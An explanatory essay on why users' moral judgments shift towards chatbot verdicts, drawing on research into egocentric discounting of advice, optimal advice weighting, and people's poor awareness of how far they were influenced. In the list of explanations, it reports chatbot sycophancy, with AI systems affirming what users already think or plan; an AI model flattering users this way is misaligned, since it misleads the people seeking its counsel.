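# Egocentric discounting, unnoticed influence and reliance on a chatbot's moral verdicts

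## What are the two findings about advice, and what are they asked to explain?

According to psychological research on advice-taking, people give the opinions of others less weight than they should. According to research on self-knowledge, people often misjudge how far an outside influence moved them. Since 2022, experimenters have reported that users' moral judgments shift towards a chatbot's answer, even when the users know that a machine wrote it. The two older findings may help explain this shift, but that isn't obvious, because the first seems to suggest that users would resist the chatbot's advice.

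In an invented example, a woman has promised to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200. Before she hands it over, a stranger offers her $350. She thinks she should probably keep her word but isn't sure, so she asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to back out. The chatbot says it wouldn't be, because her uncle can easily find another laptop and will understand if she tells him early. She sells to the stranger. When a friend asks her about it the next day, she says she was already leaning that way.

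The woman is the advisee, the person who makes the final judgment. The chatbot is the advisor, the person or system whose opinion the advisee receives. Its answer is a moral verdict, a statement of what is right or wrong to do in a given case, with or without reasons.

Egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight than would make one's judgments most accurate. "Egocentric" here means that the extra weight goes to one's own opinion, and doesn't imply selfishness. Underestimation of influence means believing that advice changed one's judgment less than it did.

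Some numbers make the difference plainer. Suppose the woman rates how acceptable it would be to break the promise, from 0 (plainly wrong) to 100 (plainly fine). Before she asks, she says 20. The chatbot's answer amounts to 80. Afterwards she says 50. She has travelled 30 of the 60 points between her view and the chatbot's, so the advice had a weight of one half. If the chatbot is right about such cases much more often than she is, she would have done better to move further, and her one half is a case of discounting. (What "right" means for a moral question is a hard problem, and any charge that she relied too much has to face it as well.)

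Her belief about how far the advice moved her is a separate matter. Suppose she would have stayed at 20 without the chatbot but thinks she would have drifted to 40 by herself. She then credits the chatbot with 10 points when it moved her 30. She has underestimated its influence, whatever weight she should have given the advice. An advisee can discount advice heavily and know exactly how far it moved her, or accept it completely and believe it had no effect.

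### How many people ask, and how many follow

The moral questions people ask chatbots tend to be everyday ones. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* gives the examples of whether to tell a friend that their boyfriend is cheating and whether to step in when someone tells an off-colour joke. Pollsters mostly ask about the wider category of advice on personal matters. Three polls sampled the general public or people online: Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed an online panel for *Large Language Models in the UK*, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on AI advisors, included a questionnaire about its participants' habits.

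| Source | Respondents | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever, for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Ipsos | British adults aged 16–75, July 2025 | Ever, for advice about personal problems or issues | 18% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use chatbots weekly, December 2025 | At least occasionally, for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions | 31% |
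| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, May 2026 | For advice on difficult situations with other people | 53% |
| *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* | 121 participants in an experiment | At least a few times a week, for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas | 45% |

Much of the spread arises because the percentages are of different groups. Rainie and Husser, who ran the Elon survey, screened 4,031 US adults online and found that 27% used AI for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose, which could include chatting for amusement. The 53% applies only to that group, so it comes to about 14% of the adults screened. Enock and Margetts's 31% also applies to only part of their sample and comes to roughly 21% of everyone they surveyed. As shares of everyone surveyed, the figures from the four larger surveys range from 10% to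 about 21%. The top of that range is probably too high for Britain as a whole, because 93% of the people on Enock and Margetts's panel had used a chatbot, against 58% in a 2026 Ipsos poll that they cite. The 121 experimental participants are even less typical, since 43% of them used chatbots several times a day. The share also varies with age, and Pew Research Center reports that one in five US adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots.

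It is harder to say how much of this is moral advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorted conversations instead of questioning people. It drew a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from distinct users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The classifier found about 38,000, or 6%. Health, career, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of these, and the other five topics, including ethics, made up the rest, so fewer than 1.5% of all the conversations were requests for guidance on ethics.

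That figure surely undercounts moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. The laptop question would probably have gone under relationships or personal finance.

For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans in two surveys in 2025 how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Respondents who prayed and attended services more often tended to ask a chatbot for moral advice more often, with a correlation of 0.31 in one survey and 0.33 in the other. The main reason seems to be that religious respondents seek more moral advice in general. They also turned more often to the thirteen non-religious sources, human and other, on the researchers' list, and this general habit accounted for most of the link. A belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral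 matters accounted for a smaller part. Zheng and colleagues note that seeking advice need not mean following it.

Some users do follow a chatbot's moral advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI system, describes a group of conversations in which users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing about spending, dating, drinking and much else. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do. Users replied with phrases like "you're right" and "I'll do it", and often adopted the AI's moral language. These conversations ran from about ten exchanges to more than two hundred. They don't establish how often users follow such advice.

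The best evidence of how often people follow a chatbot's advice is a trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent twenty minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Among those who considered their problem very severe, 62% said so.

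The 75.6% figure is the share of participants who reported following the advice, not the weight they gave it. Someone who already meant to see a doctor, and whom GPT-4o told to see one, "followed" the advice without changing their mind. The control group is another reason for caution, because 59.5% of the people who had only talked about hobbies also reported following advice from the conversation, though GPT-4o did make suggestions about hobbies and some of those reports were no doubt true. The gap of 16 points is a safer guide to what was special about personal advice, but it still rests on self-reports. Participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to follow it, which counts against the idea that they simply did what they had planned. But this is a correlation, and Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how surprising the advice was.

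None of that advice was about right and wrong as such. In a later experiment that came closer to a moral choice, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to no one, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. So people can admire an advisor and still do roughly what they would have done anyway. The result is weaker evidence that users would resist a verdict they disliked, because the chatbot affirmed what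 the user already had in mind 87% of the time, compared with 47% for the human advisors.

### Why neither finding is enough by itself

Luettgau and colleagues found their result surprising. They point out that people in earlier studies followed human advice selectively, rejected guidance that conflicted with their prior opinions, and often resisted recommendations from algorithms. Those findings suggested that the participants would disregard much of what GPT-4o told them.

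Egocentric discounting adds to the difficulty because it means, by definition, giving advice too little weight. If users treat a chatbot as they treat other advisors, they rely on it too little. Over-reliance means giving advice more weight than some stated standard allows. When that standard is accuracy, a habit of giving advice too little weight cannot by itself produce over-reliance. Either users don't over-rely on the chatbot by that standard, or they stop discounting advice when it comes from a chatbot or concerns a moral question.

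The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because people who discount advice can still be moved by it. The woman with the laptop moved 30 points out of 60, which is a large change of mind, and she may still have moved less than she should. A small weight can also tip a yes-or-no decision. Had she started at 45, a weight of one fifth would have taken her to 52, past the middle of the scale. When many people are close to undecided, many can follow the advice even if each gives it little weight. A shift towards the verdict therefore doesn't refute discounting, though a shift larger than the advice deserves would count against it.

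Underestimation of influence leaves a different gap, because it could explain why people fail to correct for an influence but not why the influence occurred. A person who believes she reached a view alone has no reason to ask whether advice should have swayed her. In a 2023 study of moral advice from a language model, mentioned in Scientific American, participants denied an influence that the comparison between groups revealed.

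Putting the two findings together helps only a little. A user who is sure that she takes advice with a pinch of salt may well be less careful with it. That would make her an easier target, but something still has to do the persuading. The candidates below do not exclude one another, and the evidence has to sort out how much each contributes:

- Users discount the chatbot as they would any advisor, and what experiments pick up is the partial weight that remains. In that case discounting survives and there may be no over-reliance to explain.
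- Discounting needs an opinion to protect, and people who turn to a chatbot often haven't formed one. The woman had a first judgment of 20. A user who asks before thinking has nothing to set against the verdict.
- Users defer, meaning that they adopt the view because the chatbot holds it and not because they have judged the reasons. The belief in chatbots as moral authorities that Zheng and colleagues measured would fit this.
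- The reasons do the work. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when its justification was bad. If reasons are what matter, a bare verdict should move people much less than an argued one.
- The verdict was the user's own to begin with. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or plans. Anthropic's automated grader found it in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, and 35% of the users in the Elon survey said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Users who follow such a verdict have not changed their minds, though they may come away surer of them.
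- Users fail to notice the influence and so never correct for it. This could prolong the effect of deference, of persuasive reasons or of having no prior opinion, but it needs one of them to start the process.

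## How strongly do people discount advice, and why?

To show that people give advice too little weight, researchers have to measure the weight people give it and work out the weight people should give it. They usually use the judge–advisor design, in which a person makes a first judgment, receives advice, and then makes a final judgment. Most questions are factual, so that researchers can check whether the advice helped.

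Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students in what year the Suez Canal first opened. His sample question pairs a first estimate of 1905 with an estimate of 1830 from an "advisor K". Suppose the student then settles on 1885. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first judgment to advice that the final judgment travels:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first) = (1885 − 1905) ÷ (1830 − 1905) = −20 ÷ −75 ≈ 0.27

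A weight of 0 means that the student ignored the advice, 1 means that she adopted it completely, and 0.5 means that she moved halfway to the advisor's guess. The canal opened in 1869, so her first guess was 36 years too late and the advisor's was 39 years too early. The halfway point would have been almost exactly right, but she stopped at 1885, which is 16 years too late.

The measure misses some effects of advice. When a person moves away from the advice, the weight is negative, but researchers typically record it as zero, which slightly raises the averages. Such moves are rare. In Yaniv's first study, the final estimate lay between the first estimate and the advice more than 95% of the time. When the advice matches the first judgment, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined, even though hearing someone agree may well make a person more confident. The weight would often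 be undefined for advice from a chatbot that mostly affirms what the user thinks.

### The weight that would make judgments most accurate

Call the error in the advisee's first judgment e(self) and the error in the advice e(advisor). Assume that both people are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero over many questions, and that the errors are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. If the advisee gives the advice a weight of w, the error in her final judgment is

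(1 − w) × e(self) + w × e(advisor)

Write σ² for the variance of an error, which for an unbiased person is the average squared distance from the truth. Variances of independent errors add up once each has been multiplied by the square of its weight, so the variance of the final error is

V(w) = (1 − w)² × σ²(self) + w² × σ²(advisor)

The best weight is the one that makes V smallest. The slope of V is −2(1 − w)σ²(self) + 2wσ²(advisor), and setting it to zero gives

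w = σ²(self) ÷ (σ²(self) + σ²(advisor))

So advice deserves more weight when the advisor is more accurate and the advisee is less accurate. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same formula slightly differently. In its example, the advisee's error variance is three times the advisor's, so the advice should get 75% of the weight. As long as both people make some errors, neither opinion should get a weight of zero.

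When the two people are equally good, the formula gives σ² ÷ 2σ², or one half, so they should average their estimates. Averaging halves the error variance, since V(½) = ¼σ² + ¼σ² = ½σ², because one person's error often cancels part of the other's, as with the two guesses about the canal. Averaging helps less when people share their mistakes, perhaps because they learned their dates from the same bad textbook, but it is still the best that two equals can do.

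The curve is quite flat near its lowest point, so discounting an equally good advisor loses fairly little accuracy. An advisee who gives such an advisor a weight of 0.3 ends up with a variance of 0.58σ² and gets 84% of the improvement that averaging would have brought. Discounting a much better advisor loses far more. If the advisee's error variance is 9 and the advisor's is 1, the best weight is 0.9 and brings the variance down to 0.9, but a weight of 0.3 leaves it at 4.5.

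People have to guess these variances. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that an advisee who overestimates her relative accuracy threefold gives an equally good advisor a weight of only one quarter. She would do better to average the two estimates without judging who is more accurate. This is one reason researchers often take a weight of 0.5 as the default standard when they draw advisee and advisor from the same pool.

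### What the early experiments found

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training in making judgments from cues, then took away the feedback and offered advice. According to Yaniv, their participants moved about 20–30% of the way towards the advisor. All of them took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves, as the formula recommends. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer explain by people's reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, seemingly to share responsibility when a mistake would be costly. So people feel some pressures to take advice, and the weight that experimenters observe is the net effect of all the pressures for and against taking it.

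The term "egocentric discounting" comes from Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), which measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. Participants distinguished good advice from poor advice but discounted both. In one study, they discounted advice even though they saw the correct answer after every question and could track how accurate the advice was. They also formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

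Yaniv's 2004 paper has the most detailed numbers. In its first study, 30 students answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events. Each student then saw an estimate drawn at random from fifty that other students had given, and earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had a mean weight below one half. Since the advisors were fellow students and slightly more accurate on average, nothing about them justified so low a weight.

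Yaniv also used the correct answers to calculate the best weight to give the advice on each question. It averaged 0.44, so by this standard the students underweighted the advice by 0.17. Even so, a single opinion from someone no more expert than themselves cut their average error by about 20%, from 56.2 years to 44.8. Adding the missing 0.17 on every question would have gained them only another 3–6%, a difference that could be due to chance and that again fits the flat curve.

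Four experiments that Soll and Larrick published in 2009 changed the understanding of how people discount advice. According to Bednarik and Schultze, participants chose either their own estimate or the advisor's outright in close to half of the cases, took a simple average in about 20%, and combined the two in some other way in the rest. Choosing is usually worse than averaging. If the estimates are independent and unbiased, the variance of their average is (σ²(self) + σ²(advisor)) ÷ 4, so choosing the more accurate person's estimate beats averaging only if the other person's error variance is more than three times as large and the advisee can tell who is more accurate.

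### How large the effect is across studies

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight of advice was 0.39, higher than the 0.2–0.3 found in early studies but below 0.5.

The description of the advisor made the clearest difference to how much weight participants gave the advice. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. The gap between 32% and 37% is uncertain. It was statistically significant in one of the analyses, but Bailey and colleagues conclude that people hardly distinguished a poor advisor from an unknown one. The 48% looks close to the ideal of one half, but participants may still have given good advisors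 too little weight, because an advisor who really is better than the participant deserves more than half. The actual accuracy of the advice also predicted its weight when Bailey and colleagues tested it alone. But they could calculate accuracy for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of the analysis that tested the predictors together, so it is unclear how much accuracy matters once apparent quality is taken into account.

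On average, people may give advice somewhat less weight than 0.39. The spread of results suggested that studies with low weights were missing from the published record, and recording movement away from the advice as zero also raises the average.

The result most relevant to moral advice is that, when the advisor's description was neutral, participants moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. If one half is the right weight, participants didn't discount advice on the second kind of question. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people treat agreement as the test of correctness where no definite answer exists, or that they feel less sure of themselves.

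The 55% may not apply to moral questions, however. The "subjective or uncertain" category includes ratings of doctors, but also forecasts of coffee sales, which are uncertain but not a matter of opinion. People may give a stranger's sales forecast more than half the weight simply because they know little about coffee sales. Bailey and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Van Swol that found the opposite for personal taste, with people taking more advice on a hard factual question than on what they liked. Moral questions could resemble either case, since people may feel unsure of the answer and still feel that they should decide it for themselves.

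### Why an average weight misleads

Suppose ten people each rate an action 20 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 100 (right), then hear advice equivalent to a rating of 80. If all ten move 30% of the way toward the advice, they end at 38 and still think the action more wrong than right. If seven ignore the advice and three adopt it fully, the average weight on advice is again 0.3, but three people have reversed their verdict. We therefore can't tell from the average alone how many people changed their minds.

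Real data look like a blend of these two groups. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the individual weights were between 0 and about 0.3, 20% were near the middle, and 22% were 0.7 or more. So although the students discounted advice as a group, they moved most or all of the way to it more than a fifth of the time.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, examined this pattern in more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They sorted each response into declining the advice (a weight of 0), adopting it (a weight of 1) or compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But the mix varied widely between studies and between people, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. These results conflict less with Soll and Larrick's than they seem to, because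 the simple averages and other mixtures that make up about half of Soll and Larrick's cases all count as compromises here.

The three responses may also have different causes, so an explanation of why some people refuse advice may not explain why others move only a third of the way towards it. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model advice-taking as two steps. People first decide quickly whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and those who compromise then make a more effortful decision about how far to move. Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to an experiment in which people estimated the distances between European capitals. When advice was very close to their first estimate, people gave it less weight mainly in the quick step, because they didn't bother to revise. The general tendency to favour one's own opinion appeared in the effortful step.

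### What happens when the advice is far from one's own view

Yaniv's second and third studies varied the distance between the student's first estimate and the advice. In the second, with 48 students, the computer picked advice from a pool of 120 real estimates so that it lay on average about 24, 50 or 94 years away. In the third, with 76 students, it made up the advice by adding or subtracting roughly 18, 43 or 72 years. Yaniv split each group in half by how accurate the first estimates had been. These were the mean weights of advice:

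| Study and students | Near advice | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, more knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Second study, less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Third study, more knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Third study, less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more knowledgeable students gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own answer. Yaniv guesses that they thought "I guess the advisor is wrong", while the less knowledgeable students thought "I guess I am wrong". The less knowledgeable students in the second study gave near and distant advice about the same weight, close to one half. So people who know little about a question may not discount a stranger's answer at all, even when it is far from their own.

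Distant advice can move people further than near advice even when they give it less weight. In the third study, the more knowledgeable students shifted about 5 or 6 years towards near advice (a weight of 0.31 × a distance of 18 years) and about 17 years towards far advice (0.23 × 72). A moral verdict that contradicts the user outright could likewise get a low weight and still change their mind more than one that differs only slightly. If the advice is distant enough, the change itself may also shrink, as Yaniv notes for very extreme messages in research on attitudes.

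A 1966 experiment in that research, by Bochner and Insko, is closer to practical advice. As Yaniv describes it, people read a message that recommended a number of hours of sleep a night, from eight down to none. The fewer hours it recommended, the smaller the share of the distance readers moved from their own opinion toward the recommendation. When the recommendation was extreme, they began to argue against it or criticize its source.

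People can also choose which advisors to listen to based on how far the advice is from their own opinion. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed 170 students two, four or eight estimates at once. The students tended to drop the estimates furthest from their own and combine the rest. Dropping outliers is a good idea, but the students would have done better to drop the estimates furthest from the group's consensus, because comparing estimates with their own led them to keep advisors who shared their mistakes.

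### Four explanations of discounting

**Access to one's own reasons.** Yaniv's explanation is that people know their own reasons for a belief but usually don't know the advisor's. If they weight an opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, they will give their own more weight. People who know more can recall more evidence for their view, so they should discount advice more, and in all three of Yaniv's studies they did. In the first study, the more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the rest gave it 0.33. In the third, students also gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth than away from it, presumably because they could recall more evidence for it.

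These results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. People who know roughly how accurate they are should rely on themselves more when they know more, regardless of how much they can see of the advisor's reasons.

Trouche and colleagues (2018) ran a sharper test in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, swapping the labels on some answers. Participants saw their own earlier answer presented as someone else's advice, and another answer presented as their own. They favoured whichever answer they took to be theirs, though they should have preferred the "advice" if people favour the answer they have reasons for. They may have made up reasons for the other answer on the spot, but time pressure, which should have made this harder, didn't weaken the preference. So the reasons that originally led someone to an answer can't fully explain why they favour it.

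If people discount advice at least partly because they can't see the advisor's reasons, they are likely to give more weight to a chatbot that argues for its verdict than to the advisors in these experiments, who mostly gave only a number.

**Belief in one's own superiority.** People may discount advice because they think they are better judges than the advisor. By the formula, a weight of 0.27 on advice is correct for someone who believes that her error variance is a bit more than a third of the advisor's. Such a belief isn't far-fetched, since most people rate themselves above average at driving and getting on with others. Yaniv objects that mere self-flattery wouldn't make people respond as they do to the quality of the advice and the limits of their own knowledge. This counts against a blanket belief in one's superiority, but people could still judge relative ability sensibly and then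 add a little in their own favour.

In an experiment reported in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants discounted advice to the usual extent even though they got feedback on every trial and explicit information about their own and the advisor's attributes. Knowing how good they and their advisors were should have removed the extra discounting. They adapted sensibly to different advisors, but on average still missed out on 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

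Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested the two explanations against each other. Participants estimated how many points basketball teams scored per game, with advisors who were better than they were, about as good, or worse. They took more advice from better advisors, but even then they gave their own estimates more weight than the advice. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither access to one's own reasons nor belief in one's superiority adequately explains why people favour their own estimates.

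A related account attributes discounting to particular judgments rather than a general self-image. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found that people's confidence in their first decision and their trust in the advice together predicted how much they discounted it. This helps predict discounting but leaves open why people are so confident in their first decision and so distrustful of the advice.

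**Anchoring on the first estimate.** Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little away from it. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, an advisee who anchors would stay close to her first estimate, so she would think less about the advice and stop adjusting too soon. The paper adds that anchoring and unequal access to reasons can operate together.

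Anchoring plausibly explains why some people move a third of the way towards the advice and stop. It is a weaker explanation for people who adopt the advice completely, and those who don't revise at all may have rejected the advice rather than adjusted too little. Anchoring also doesn't easily explain another result from Soll and Mannes. Their participants tended to average two other people's estimates when combining them, but often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, even though the feedback about past accuracy was identical. If any number that comes first can act as an anchor, it shouldn't matter so much whose number it is. A defender of anchoring could reply that people anchor more strongly on numbers they have worked out themselves, but that explanation is already partly about the self.

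**Caution against bad or self-interested advice.** Advice from strangers in a laboratory is honest, and the experimenter knows how good it is, but advice elsewhere can be careless or manipulative. Trouche and colleagues propose that people favour their own opinions because those who try to influence them rarely have exactly the same interests. On this view, discounting is a reasonable habit that costs people money when they bring it into an experiment.

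Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* uses simulations to test whether discounting advice could be beneficial. In each simulated population, 1,000 agents made 60 decisions each, combining their own estimate with another agent's advice using a fixed weight. More accurate agents were more likely to pass their weight on to the next generation. With honest and equally good advice, the best weight was one half, as the formula requires. But when advisors gave a wildly wrong answer less than 1% of the time, populations evolved to put 70–80% of the weight on their own estimates, even though most agents never received such an answer. That is about the weight people put on their own estimates in experiments. Similar weights evolved when advice was honest but about 30% noisier than the agent's own estimate, and some discounting evolved even when agents differed only in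 how strongly they expressed their confidence.

The simulations show that caution could be beneficial, but not that people discount advice for this reason. Jaquiery points out that the bad advice was extreme and that the agents couldn't notice when it was implausible, though a person might. One of the chapter's predictions is that people should discount less when a question has objective criteria, but Bailey and colleagues found the opposite for neutrally described advisors. Still, caution fits the uneven reputations that Yaniv and Kleinberger observed and people's reluctance to trust an unknown advisor much more than a poor one. It is compatible with most of the evidence, but partly because it predicts so little about how much people should discount in any particular case.

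People may favour their own judgement partly because they prefer to decide alone. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 3,500 people in a dozen countries about how they would approach everyday decisions. The most common preference was to rely on one's own intuition or deliberation rather than on friends or a crowd, and this preference was stronger in societies that prize independence. But people who would rather decide alone may still use advice once they have it. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of a country's individualism on how much weight people gave to advice.

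### A first opinion, a numerical scale and a true answer

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies and describes a typical laboratory experiment. Participants answer a set of quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and revise their answers within minutes. They usually have no say in whether they receive the advice, and they have no past or future relationship with the advisor. The woman with the laptop, by contrast, chose to ask a chatbot she may have consulted many times before, and both her question and its answer were in words.

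Most of the explanations apply only if she had an opinion before she asked. Without one, she has no anchor, no reasons supporting her own view, and no answer to think better than the chatbot's. Only caution could still lead her to discount the verdict. In the experiments that produced the weights of 0.2 to 0.4, every participant had to write down an answer before seeing any advice.

The formula also works only for answers on a numerical scale, and Yaniv says that verbal advice doesn't suit this kind of weighting. Researchers can ask people to rate how wrong an action is from 0 to 100, but a chatbot that says "it depends on whether you promised" hasn't given a rating, and may have changed what the user thinks the question is.

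The claim that people take too little advice also requires a true answer to compare their estimates with. Each σ² in the derivation measures distance from the truth, and Yaniv could show that 0.27 was too low only because he knew when the canal had opened. He separates matters of fact from matters of taste, where it is unclear how a person should combine her own preference with a friend's. Moral questions may fit neither category. Without a standard for who is nearer the right answer, a researcher can measure how far a user moved towards a verdict but can't say whether the user moved too little or too much.

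## Do people know how much advice has moved them?

In judge–advisor experiments, researchers rarely ask participants how much weight they gave the advice. They calculate it from the participants' judgments, as Yaniv did with his questions about dates. As a result, we have plenty of evidence about how much people use advice but very little about how much they think they use it. The few studies that come close to comparing the two directly can't establish whether people usually underestimate the influence of advice. The argument that they do rests mostly on research into other kinds of influence.

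*Misjudging our Influence on Others* (Rader, 2015) measured how far advice moved people and asked them how much impact it had had, but didn't report their answers because the dissertation was about advisors. Each of 166 advisees rated a job candidate, saw an advisor's rating, and then gave a final rating. On average, they moved 52% of the way towards the advisor's rating. The next day, the advisors estimated how far their advisees had moved, and their average guess was 58%. The guesses had a correlation of 0.50 with the actual shifts.

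In *Taking advice, using information and knowing what you are doing*, Harries and Harvey (2000) asked people to forecast sales from four pieces of information, then to state the weight they had placed on each piece and the weight they should have placed on it. The two sets of answers were very similar. People may have weighed the information as they thought they should, but Harries and Harvey suspect that people partly describe an ideal when asked what they did. Participants also stated more appropriate weights after each forecast than at the end, so a report made long after a decision is probably worse than one made immediately.

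Some indirect evidence comes from experiments with advice that people have every reason to ignore. In Schultze (2010), *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (roughly, "the overuse of invalid advice"), judges saw numbers that supposedly came from a random generator and had no validity, but still gave them some weight. In four later experiments of this kind, judges moved towards useless advice even after the researchers had allowed for how much they meant to use it. So people can give advice more weight than they intend. But how much people intend to use advice isn't the same as how much they later believe they used it, and Schultze found that some of the overuse arose because judges misperceived how valid the numbers were.

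People seem to know roughly which advisors influence them most. *Advice-taking in the Dates task*, an appendix to Jaquiery's thesis, describes earlier results in which participants rated the more influential advisors as more trustworthy. But a person could rank her advisors correctly and still misjudge how much any of them had influenced her.

### Real causes and plausible ones

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they made a choice, people name a cause that seems plausible, often one that anyone in their culture would name. They are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

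In their best-known example, 52 shoppers at a stall compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and about 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked.

Most of those denials could have been true. If position had made no difference, each pair would have attracted about 25% of the choices. Position need only have changed the choice of about a fifth of the shoppers to produce the observed pattern. A comparison between groups can prove that some people are wrong about an influence, but it can't identify them, and the same limit applies to most of the experiments below.

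Another study, by Nisbett and Bellows, avoids part of this problem because participants estimated how strongly each factor had affected them. They judged a person's intelligence, flexibility, sympathy and likeability, then estimated the influence of factors such as her appearance and academic record. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) report in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* that the participants' estimates were highly inaccurate and no better than those of observers. If people could see what had moved them, they should have done better than observers who were only guessing.

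Advice, unlike the position of a pair of stockings, is an obvious reason to give for a choice. "My sister told me to" is a respectable reason for seeing a doctor. So Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will mention advice when it seems like something that would sway a sensible person, and leave it out when it doesn't.

### Misremembering the starting point

An advisee can't tell how far advice has moved her unless she knows what she thought before, and people easily overlook this. In another of Rader's studies, participants imagined having given someone advice. Of those who didn't know the advisee's initial opinion, 62% thought they had enough information to judge their influence accurately. Only 31% thought so if Rader had first asked them why the initial opinion mattered.

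An advisee may lose track of her first opinion, even though it was her own. Bem and McConnell (1970) asked students how much control students should have over their university's courses. A week later the students wrote essays against their own position, which shifted their attitudes. When the experimenters asked them to recall their original attitudes, the students gave answers that resembled their new ones, and they perceived little or no change.

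Goethals and Reckman (1973) found the same after face-to-face persuasion. High-school students gave their opinions on bussing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. They later discussed it in small groups with students who shared their view and one person secretly working for the experimenters, who argued strongly for the other side. The students shifted towards that person's position, then recalled their original opinions as closer to their new ones than to what they had actually said. Control students, who had no such discussion, remembered their opinions well. None of the students who had shifted said the discussion had changed their mind, though some said it had made them more aware of the issues.

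Wolfe and Williams (2018) give enough numbers in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* to estimate the size of the error. At the start of a semester, students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers recruited only those with fairly firm views, 128 for the first experiment and 117 for the second. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words presenting evidence for one side. The students rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to recall their answer from the start of the semester.

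In the table, a rating of 1 means the firmest belief in the student's original view, 5 means unsure, and 9 means the firmest belief in the opposite view. The last column is the rating after reading minus the recalled rating, which is the change a student would infer from memory.

| Text | Before | After | Recalled "before" | Actual change | Remembered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, opposing | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
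| First experiment, supporting | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Second experiment, opposing | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Second experiment, supporting | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read a text opposing their view remembered only about a quarter of the change in their opinion. Part of that change would have happened without the text, because people who give firm answers once tend to give milder ones the next time. Even students who read a supporting text drifted towards the middle, and subtracting their drift leaves about 1.4 points that the opposing text can account for.

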